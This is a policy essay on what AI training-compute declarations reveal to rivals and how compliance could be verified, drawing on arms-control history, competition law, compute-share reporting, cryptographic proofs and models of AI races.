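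Ranges can hide dates too. If the company declared only that its 90-day run would start in the first quarter of 2027, the run could end on any day from 31 March to 28 June. But if the rules required it to file exactly one month before the start, anyone who learned the filing date could calculate the start and end dates. To prevent this, the rules would have to require filing "at least a month" before the start, and the recipient would have to keep the filing date secret or release forms in batches.

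Researchers who want to follow the growth of AI lose most from wide ranges. If a company's runs grew 4.5-fold a year, they would take about 18 months to move from the bottom of a tenfold range to the top, and its declarations would not change during that time.

### How fast an old figure loses value

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this growth will slow because investors will increase their spending in smaller steps while returns are uncertain, and because larger projects take longer to turn into products. The table therefore includes a slower rate as well. For each publication delay, it shows how many times larger a new frontier run would be than the run whose figure is being published.

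| Delay | If compute grows 4.5-fold a year | If compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 20 | 4 |

If a competitor can already estimate the size of a new run to within a factor of 3, it would do worse to rely only on a published figure that is too small by more than that. A figure becomes that outdated after about 9 months at the faster growth rate and about 19 months at the slower one, so a short delay that was enough in 2024 may protect less if growth has slowed.

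A competent rival could use a series of old figures to correct for growth, though. Suppose a regulator published the size of each of the invented company's runs a year after it started. By December 2028, the rival would know that the company's runs had grown from 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2027 to 1.6 × 10^27 in December 2027. Assuming the same growth rate, it would estimate a run starting in December 2028 at about 4.2 × 10^27. This estimate could be badly wrong if the company had changed its plans, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but it would be easy to calculate.

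Some of what a figure reveals stays useful long after publication. Even a year after a model's release, a competitor that was still behind could use the model's training compute to help judge how efficient the developer's methods were.

### The conflict with warning

Dates lose their value much faster than compute figures, because a competitor can't prepare for a launch that has already happened. The invented model would probably launch between late June and late October 2027. If the company published the run's end date after the launch, a competitor would learn something about how long the final work had taken, but it would be too late to launch first.

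A government that wants to respond to a run before it finishes needs to know about it by 29 May. If it learns the end date by then, it also has at least a month to tell its own companies before the earliest likely launch. Publishing early enough for the government to respond therefore also gives it time to use the information.

One way to protect the declarer is to give different recipients the form at different times. A domestic regulator could receive it in February, and the public could see it after the launch. Outsiders could still check the form for lies if it were published late, because satellite companies keep old images and former employees remember what they worked on. For example, a researcher in 2028 could show that a company had trained a model in March 2027 at a site it hadn't declared.

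Publishing late can protect the declarer when the recipient who needs the warning isn't a rival. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the recipient is a rival, so the two governments could delay only some fields. To give the other side some warning, a government could declare early that a run below 10^27 FLOP will start in the first quarter. It could withhold the exact compute, the end date and the data categories until the model was on sale.

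### Arms-control data

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in START I, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that they signed on 31 July 1991. Each side gave the other detailed lists of its missiles, bombers and bases. Article VIII allowed either side to publish the lists as they stood on 1 September 1990, 11 months before the signing. The two sides had to consult each other about publishing later data, and they had to keep exact coordinates and site diagrams secret unless both agreed to release them.

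New START, which the United States and Russia followed from 2011, relied more on totals. Article VII let either side publish three combined totals: deployed missiles and bombers, their warheads, and launchers and bombers. Each side could also publish details of its own weapons, but needed a joint commission's agreement to publish details of the other's. Coordinates, site diagrams and weapons' unique identifiers stayed secret unless the commission decided otherwise.

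The totals for 1 September 2022 showed 1,549 Russian warheads and 1,420 American ones, against a treaty limit of 1,550. The public could see that both countries had declared numbers within the limit, but not where the warheads were or which missiles carried them. A statistical office would have refused to publish either total because each came from a single declarer. The totals were still useful because the treaty limited the total, and the governments mainly wanted to keep the breakdown out of public view.

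The same approach could suit an AI treaty that limited each country's total compute for large training runs, but it would work less well for a limit on individual runs.

Under both treaties, Washington and Moscow exchanged detailed data, updated them and sent inspectors to check them. Russia stopped providing data in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026. The publication rules kept information from other countries and the public. AI developers usually worry most about the competitor that would receive the data, and the START rules gave no protection against that.

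### Tests from competition law

Rivals that can see each other's recent sales and prices can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Competition authorities therefore want exchanged data to be too old or too aggregated for one company to follow another, which is also what a declarer would want.

In 1996 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission set out conditions under which hospitals and doctors could normally exchange price and cost surveys without being challenged:

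- A third party had to collect the data.
- The data that participants received had to be more than three months old.
- Each published statistic had to cover at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25% of it.
- Readers must not be able to identify any provider's figures.

The three companies in the earlier example would fail because there are too few of them and A contributes 53% of the total. A larger group might also fail. Epoch AI estimates total computing capacity for five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Five shares average 20%, so the largest stays within the 25% limit only if the others aren't much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably had less than half. That would make OpenAI's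 share of their combined total at least 20–30%, so it may well have exceeded the limit.

Both agencies withdrew these conditions in 2023. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, argued that pricing algorithms and machine learning had made old data more useful to competitors, so a three-month delay no longer guaranteed safety. Her objection is especially relevant to AI developers, who are better equipped than hospitals to use old figures.

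European authorities have been stricter about the age of data. In 1992 the European Commission banned a system that used British vehicle registrations to show tractor makers each competitor's sales in small areas over short periods. Four companies had about 80% of the market, so the Commission thought the system would remove what uncertainty was left between them. It regarded data on individual companies as recent for about a year. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998.

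The Commission's current guidelines set no fixed age at which data count as historic. Data may qualify if, for example, they are several times older than the usual interval between price negotiations. The nearest equivalent in AI might be the interval between large pretraining runs. If that is about six months, as gw guessed for OpenAI, "several times older" would mean a delay of roughly one to two years.

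These tests also show that the invented form is sensitive, because competition authorities worry most about companies telling each other their future plans, and the form consists almost entirely of such plans. A law could require developers to declare their plans to a regulator, but developers that agreed privately to exchange them would need legal advice first.

### Publishing shares of compute

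The most detailed current proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), would have each company regularly report what fraction of its computing it spends on different activities, and have outside auditors check the report. It would not publish exact amounts or totals over several companies. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants to slow AI development, and such reports could show that a company had moved chips away from making its models more capable.

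A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the use of different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. It might publish the result every two weeks. The paper gives an example of the share of computing a company devotes to each purpose before and after it slows down.

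| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The report would also explain the method, estimate the error, give the conversion rates between chips and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the report in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, so that false statements would carry a penalty. They would like it to move into financial reports or a stronger law as soon as possible.

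If a law capped capabilities work at 20% of a company's compute, the company could show compliance by reporting only the share it used. The report would include none of the five fields on the invented form. But outsiders already estimate the company's total compute, so they could multiply it by the share to estimate how much went to capabilities work.

Suppose they think the invented company has computing power equal to a million H100 chips. From the "before" column, they can estimate that it uses 640,000 of them to improve its models and 190,000 to serve customers. At $3 per chip-hour, serving customers would cost it about $190 million every two weeks. A competitor that also knew the company's revenue could estimate its profit margin.

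If the estimated total is wrong, these amounts are wrong by the same factor. Changes from one report to the next are more reliable, because an error in the total affects both reports equally. Under the earlier assumptions for an older chip, the invented run needs the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. Suppose the chips are in a new cluster that stands idle until 1 March.

| Report | Capabilities | Idle | Everything else |
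|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of February | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| First half of March | 64% | 7% | 29% |

Readers could see that the company had started using a quarter of its compute within those two weeks. They couldn't be sure it was for a single training run, since the category also includes experiments. If the share stayed high for 90 days and then dropped, a long run would be a likely explanation. Readers could also use the share to estimate the company's total compute. If satellite images showed that the new cluster had the power of 250,000 H100s, and it accounted for 25% of the company's compute, the total would be equivalent to about a million H100s. With that better estimate of the total, they could work out more accurately how much compute each published share represents.

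A company that moved chips from experiments to a training run would leave no such trace, because both count as capabilities work. The reports would therefore reveal the most about companies that had just received new hardware or that took chips away from their customers.

Quarterly averages would hide more. The run that began on 1 March would cover 31 of the quarter's 90 days and raise the average capabilities share by about 9 percentage points instead of 25. Readers couldn't distinguish it from a smaller project that lasted all quarter. But a company could use the average to get around a limit. It could use 80% of its compute for capabilities for two weeks and 9% for the rest of the quarter, and still report 20%. An auditor who saw the two-week figures could check for this without publishing them.

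The categories also add some uncertainty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately use a broad definition, because they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. A competitor that saw 64% reported as capabilities research under this definition would overestimate how much the company spends on better models, without knowing by how much. This protects the company a little, though it would also mislead investors and the public.

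### Who needs to see the shares?

Lifland, who supports the proposal, writes that public disclosure would be ideal but is less necessary than verification. The main argument for publication is that it would build trust between companies. A blog version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), argues that competitors and the public could then believe a company that said it was slowing down, which might encourage others to follow. Competitors could get much of that assurance from an auditor's statement that the company had stayed below 20%, without seeing the other categories or a report every two weeks.

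An earlier plan from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), would have required much more openness. It suggested that companies spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company would have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read everything. But the plan admitted that companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less useful. It proposed letting companies withhold some code from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, while auditors saw all of the code.

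According to Lifland, Amodei objects to the cap on research compute that the shares would be used to check, and would rather block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Under such a rule, a published share wouldn't show whether a company had complied, so almost everything outsiders learned from it would be collateral inference. Lifland answers that auditors would still need the records, because a company could otherwise train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. That is a good argument for giving auditors the records, but it doesn't require the company to publish anything.

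On 7 December, Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argued that companies could immediately start publishing how much compute they used to train each of their models. They already know the figures, so they couldn't claim to need time to set up a new system. Publishing the figure for a model already on sale wouldn't reveal a launch date or let anyone interfere with the training run. It would still help competitors measure the developer's efficiency, and a company that believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, as Anthropic does, would have the most to lose.

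## Can compliance be proved without helping a rival?

A developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact compute, the model's design or the training data. Nobody has done this for a large run, and the designers of the most detailed recent proposal estimate that a working version is about three years away. If a treaty requires advance notice, a rival would still learn that a large run is about to start, even with a perfect proof.

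### Too little monitoring or too much

Agreements to limit arms are rare, even though two rival states could negotiate the same gains they get from building weapons against each other and save the cost of the weapons. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could end that suspicion by giving inspectors enough access, so something must be stopping states from doing so.

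They blame the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also give the monitoring side an advantage. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, State B might arm and State A might monitor it. Each round has four steps:

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement.
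2. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer.
3. B decides whether to start arming in secret, which costs money and may fail.
4. If B tried to arm, A finds out with some probability, which is higher if B admitted monitors.

A deal lasts only if neither side does better by breaking it. In a simplified version with a single round, let τ be the chance that A catches B cheating, G what B gains if it gets away with it, and L what B loses if A catches it and ends the deal. B complies if

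τ × L ≥ (1 − τ) × G

This sets a minimum for τ. To find the maximum, let E(τ) be what A could gain by using the information from monitoring against B, and D what A gains by keeping the deal. A keeps the deal if

E(τ) ≤ D

The more one side learns from monitoring its rival, the more it can gain by exploiting that information. Beyond some level of monitoring, it would rather do so than keep to the agreement. If that level is lower than the minimum needed to verify compliance, no level of monitoring works.

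Suppose G is 60 and L is 40, in any unit of value. The minimum is then 60%, because 0.6 × 40 equals 0.4 × 60. Suppose also that D is 35 and that each percentage point of detection gives A some information it could use against B.

| Value to A of the information, per percentage point | Minimum τ | Maximum τ | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 60% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% | Yes |
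| 0.7 | 60% | 50% | No |

In the full model, the game continues for many rounds, and the maximum also depends on what B could gain by expelling the monitors and arming openly. Coe and Vaynman assume that A never accuses an honest state. False alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because B might face punishment even if it complied.

If satellites and spies alone give A a 60% chance of catching B, B doesn't have to let anyone in and the trade-off disappears. It also disappears if monitoring reveals only whether B complied. In that case, according to the model, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain from cheating. With good enough monitoring, A would immediately see B start to arm, so A would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save money until B started arming.

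Cheating on an AI agreement would mean carrying out an undeclared training run. A strict limit needs closer monitoring than a loose one, because a smaller forbidden run is easier to hide. The 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore require more intrusive checks than a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three sets of negotiations, using evidence of what officials believed at the time.

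Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office, which protected him and also hid the weapons programmes. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. Inspectors couldn't check either place for weapons without learning how he was protected, and American spies had used earlier inspections to gather intelligence. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

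The United States couldn't settle the question from outside Iraq, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators searched the country thoroughly and at modest cost. So enough transparency to settle the question was possible, but Iraq's government could not safely have allowed it.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence is stronger for the claim about inspections than for the claim about war, because the United States had made removing Saddam official policy in 1998 and might have found other reasons to invade.

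Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty considered inspections of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". A navy could build a ship slightly over the weight limit without anyone noticing, but would gain little by doing so.

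Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they did in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that inspections would have revealed to France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little. American officials worried that the Japanese would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

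Britain was hiding a weakness, and an AI company could have the same reason to avoid a declaration if its next training run was much smaller than investors and competitors assumed.

Like a battleship, a large AI data centre is hard to hide, because it is slow to build and visible from orbit. But its use is hard to verify, as an aircraft factory's was, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The interwar record therefore suggests that states could agree more easily to limit the number or size of data centres than to limit what developers do in them. Although the naval treaties were easy to monitor, Japan and Germany abandoned the limits in the 1930s after political changes at home.

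The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear forces in 1964 but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. By then satellites could count missiles in fixed silos. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to find, and in the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and factory methods.

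The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned these missiles, relied on more limited inspections. The American proposal gave inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but they thought the remaining risk was acceptable. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they concluded that their generals had opposed them largely to hide waste and incompetence.

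That last detail supports the theory less well than the rest. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can always mention spying, so their public objections prove little. The British evidence is stronger because it comes from confidential cabinet papers. The arms races in the three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has affected some very large arms races. But because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, they can't show how often the trade-off was the main obstacle elsewhere.

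### How doubt leads to demands for access

Daley argues that the trade-off would get worse over time under his imagined notice treaty between the United States and China. Suppose Washington worries about what Beijing could infer from the notice form, so it removes the region and the exact compute. Chinese officials can then no longer match the run to a particular site. Opponents of the treaty in Beijing say the run might be far above the limit and demand an inspection. Washington sees the demand as confirming its fear of spying, so it puts even less in the next form.

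Better AI would let analysts detect more violations from the same data, but it would also let them infer more about everything else. A government deciding what to disclose would then have to assume the worst about its rival's current and future tools. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. Coe and Vaynman's model also allows for the opposite result, because better analysis of satellite images would raise the chance of catching a cheat without anyone's cooperation. The outcome depends on whether AI improves more at finding hidden sites or at interpreting declarations.

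Technical evidence can't settle disputes over compliance by itself, because governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often an earthquake might look like a test, but they didn't set either number. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

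Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but very difficult. The AI equivalent might be a disguised site with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which outsiders can't completely rule out. One politician could cite that possibility as proof that a treaty is worthless, while another could say that hardly any government would manage to hide such a site. More research might bring their estimates closer, but they could agree on the probability of a hidden site and still disagree on whether to sign.

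Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The system should separate the compliance signal from everything else, rather than rely on monitors' promises to ignore secrets, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The sensor in the INF negotiations was a simple filter of this kind. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't describe the tasks. He says this work doesn't show that a whole treaty system could resist a determined state, and that filterability on that scale is still conjecture.

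He would test the idea before governments commit to it. Laboratories, chip makers and national agencies could measure what each monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Scientists did similar work for the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, but the work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

Filtering wouldn't help if one side didn't want the treaty. Daley thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent, and when the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the value of secrecy. If a short lead could bring lasting dominance, a country that expected to fall behind would still welcome a warning, but the leader would have no reason to give one.

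This seems to conflict with Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is always possible when monitoring leaks nothing. But in their model one side rewards the other's restraint with a better settlement, whereas Daley's treaty offers the leading country only a warning about a rival it is already beating. The trailing country would probably have to offer something else as well, such as a trade concession.

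### Who does the filtering?

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could see everything and report only whether a state complied. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both states trusted the inspector.

Powerful states have rarely taken that risk with each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 arms-control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties themselves did the checking in 58 of 61 cases. In larger agreements they did so in only 53%, and a treaty body or an outside organisation did the rest. The version of MIRI's draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 follows the two-party pattern for the United States and China. Its technical body would give both governments everything it received, including declarations and inspection results, unfiltered. That would make a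 hidden violation less likely, but each country would have to let its main rival read its files.

Computers could do some of the filtering instead. A writer in Lawfare contrasts this with nuclear inspections, in which people had to look at secret equipment. With the right methods, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other that the answer is correct without revealing the data.

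*Verifying International Agreements on AI* would apply this to declarations that contain much more than the invented form. A developer would declare its training code, data and model parameters, but no foreign official would read them. Machines would check the declaration and give the other side a short result. Each of the several ways to do this reveals something different.

### Sealed records

A cryptographic commitment is a sealed record that others can check later. The company puts its declaration through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If the company sends the hash on 1 February 2027 and releases the file in 2028, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed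 the file.

The company has to add a long random number to the file before it calculates the hash. There are only 90 compute figures with two significant digits between 1.0 × 10^26 and 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the random number, a rival that knew the file's format could try all 90 on a laptop and see which one gave the published hash.

A company can also combine many hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal one part of a record and keep the rest secret. To prove that a particular document was among a billion in its training data, it would need to reveal only that document and about 30 hashes.

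*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper MIRI published in June 2026, proposes a treaty system in which the monitoring country would receive only signed hashes of the evidence, while the developer kept the originals. The monitor could later pick a random part of the evidence, which the developer would have to enter into a secure machine. The machine would produce a report in a format both sides had agreed on.

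The recipient learns from the hash alone that a sealed record existed by a certain date. If the developer sends new hashes throughout the run, the recipient also learns that the run is still going on. A hash doesn't show that the record is accurate, since the developer can seal a false figure.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without saying which is red. Your friend looks at the balls, puts them behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether your friend swapped them, and you both repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If you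 are right every time, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Companies could use the same idea when selling a secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a drug molecule designed by AI. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule works before committing, but the seller doesn't want to disclose the molecule's structure. For a training run, the secret would be the full record of the computation, and the statement to be proved might be "this run used less than 10^27 FLOP".

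The difficulty is cost, because proving a computation usually takes much more work than doing it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, the hypothetical $650 million run would cost $325 trillion, more than twice the world's annual economic output.

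Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid this by proving only small random samples of the work:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the model's design, its dataset and its starting parameters. It proves that it can carry out one training step with them, on examples that the auditor chooses.
2. During training, the company publishes hashes of intermediate results. A device on the network also records hashes of the data passing between machines, so that the company can't invent a run that never happened.
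3. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The company calculates that step again and proves that the numbers match both sets of hashes.

If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 of them at random has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the problem. The method is much weaker when fewer numbers are wrong. If only 0.01% were, the same check would miss the problem about 63% of the time.

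The system would enforce a cap by having each proof also update a running total of FLOP and show that the total was still below the limit. The design keeps the model's architecture secret, but the auditor can infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. The running total is also public. An auditor who saw it rise by 8.6 × 10^24 in a day could calculate the invented run's average speed, 10^20 FLOP per second, and would know the exact total at the end. The system would therefore protect the company's methods better than its compute total, although in principle the designers could keep the total secret and prove only that it was below the cap.

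Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would cost about 2–10% of the budget, or $13–65 million for the invented run. Most of this would pay for making the chips repeat a calculation exactly, which they normally don't do. Some common ways of dividing a model among chips would cost more until someone writes new software for them.

The estimate is for a system that hasn't been built. Its designers expect a first deployable version around mid-2029 and list 13 unsolved problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the main calculation in training (backpropagation) for a model with even a million parameters. If that proved impossible, the designers would have to redesign the system. The current design also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, so it would leave out much of what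 leading developers do now.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on security features built into chips. The developer and the monitor each supply encrypted data, which the chip will decrypt only for a particular program whose code both sides can read beforehand. The chip runs the program without letting anyone look inside, then signs the result to show which program produced it. For example, a program could add up the computation in a developer's logs and reveal only that the total was below 10^27 FLOP.

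The recipient then learns that one result, but both sides have to trust the hardware. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a signature from an Nvidia chip, and an American official might doubt one from a Huawei chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, attackers could probably break current versions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-equipped states.

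Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but to test a model's safety rather than to monitor its training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such hardware might one day prove that total training compute stayed within a limit. It also quotes an expert assessment that detailed checks aren't yet possible without access to the customer's code or data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is a particularly demanding use because the security features can slow it substantially. The survey adds that people can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, so even flawless hardware couldn't guarantee that the data stays secret after release.

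### A data centre that both sides trust

The two countries could instead build a small data centre that both can inspect and guard. A developer would send in its code, data and saved copies of the model. The machines would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run and compare the results with the developer's records. Only a short answer could leave the building, however much information the developer sent in.

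Two sets of chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation, even if nobody has cheated. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the adjustments made to the model and accepts small differences within a measured range. This makes checks more practical, but a dishonest developer might try to hide small changes within that range.

The recipient learns only the answers, but it can combine them. In the earlier example, a competitor that could estimate the invented run's compute to within a factor of 3 gained 3.5 bits from the exact figure. It could gain 4 bits from four well-chosen yes-or-no questions. It could first ask whether the run used more than 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, then halve the remaining range with each new question, ending with an estimate accurate to within about 7%. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could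 ask them. Daley likewise says designers should test for leakage under repeated queries.

### Counting chips

Proof that a declared run was legal wouldn't show whether the same country was secretly carrying out another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore combines checks on declared runs with searches for undeclared ones, both at known data centres and at hidden sites. A cheat would choose the method least likely to be caught. If a government had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, its chance of catching a rival that used such a site would still be 30%, even with nearly perfect checks on declared runs. That is half the minimum needed for a deal in the earlier numerical example.

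To search for undeclared runs, monitors need to know who owns the chips and where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers reports of chip ownership and location less sensitive than reports of how owners use the chips, because a competitor can't use them to copy a model. An enemy could use the locations to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk under START I, and satellites can already find most of the large sites.

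This order of sensitivity may not hold for China, because a complete chip list would expose any smuggled chips more directly than a compute figure would.

Governments could start by interviewing staff and protecting employees who report violations. These methods would need little preparation compared with new chips or network devices. But an engineer can reveal far more than whether a run was legal, so these methods do the least to limit what a rival could learn.

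The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how states could verify AI agreements, and it assumes unfavourable technical and political conditions. That assumption seems sensible for any system that depends on unfinished technology, particularly if the states most motivated to break it are also among the most capable.

### What a rival would still see

Suppose all the technology worked, and a treaty required advance notice of any run above 10^26 FLOP and banned runs above 10^27. The other country would learn much less of what is on the invented form, but it would still learn some of it.

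| Field | On the invented form | With working proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP |
| Duration | 90 days | No figure, but regular proofs would stop when the run ended |
| Start date | 1 March 2027 | Roughly when the run starts |
| Region | US Midwest | Nothing, unless the other country helps install equipment there |
| Data categories | Five categories | Whether the data break an agreed rule |

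The company could hide the end date by sending its proofs in batches, for example once a quarter, but the other country would then learn of any violation later.

If the treaty only capped runs and didn't require notice, a developer could hide even the existence of a run. Every large data centre could send the same weekly proof that no run there had exceeded 10^27 FLOP, whether it was training a model or serving customers. This can't work under a notice rule, because a country complies by disclosing that a run exists and roughly when it starts. Better cryptography can't hide these facts, even though they are the ones a rival has the most trouble finding for itself.

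## Does knowing a rival's position calm a race or speed it up?

In mathematical models of technology races, rivals tend to relax when they learn that they are far apart and take more risks when they learn that they are close. History only partly fits these models, because governments have often kept building after learning that a rival was weaker than they had feared. For AI, it is easier to document what companies did after a rival's disclosure than to show that the disclosure caused it.

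### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

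A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Racing in this model means cutting precautions rather than spending more money.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and both have an enmity of 0.9. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the other team could win with a safety just under 0.4. It would then get almost 0.4, but only 0.05 if it let the leader win, so it would race. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until its rival no longer gains by undercutting it. That happens at

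leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

A team that knows only its own capability can't do this calculation. In a two-team race, its best safety level is its capability divided by one plus its enmity, so a team with a capability of 1.0 would choose a safety of 0.53. If both teams then learned each other's capability, the leader could raise its safety to 1 if the rival's capability was only 0.1, but would cut it to 0.11 if the rival's was 0.9.

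Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how much capabilities vary. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and an upper limit. Capability has the same unit as safety, so 1 is the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Highest possible capability | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
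|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

In the bottom row, disclosure doubles the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, so a careless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When each team also knows its rival's capability, a near-tie is enough to make a careless winner likely, even if both teams are strong. If capabilities vary widely, near-ties are more common than pairs of weak teams.

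Lower enmity strengthens the case for disclosure. With an enmity of 0.5 and an upper limit of 1, disclosure reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the middle row rises from 49% to about 74% if capabilities are private and 73% if they are public, so the number of teams affects the risk far more here than what they know about each other. But if capabilities are private and the upper limit is much higher than in the table, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

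Teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Leading developers can now use scaling laws to forecast their own models' performance, so the last two columns are more relevant today.

### When a small lead decides the race

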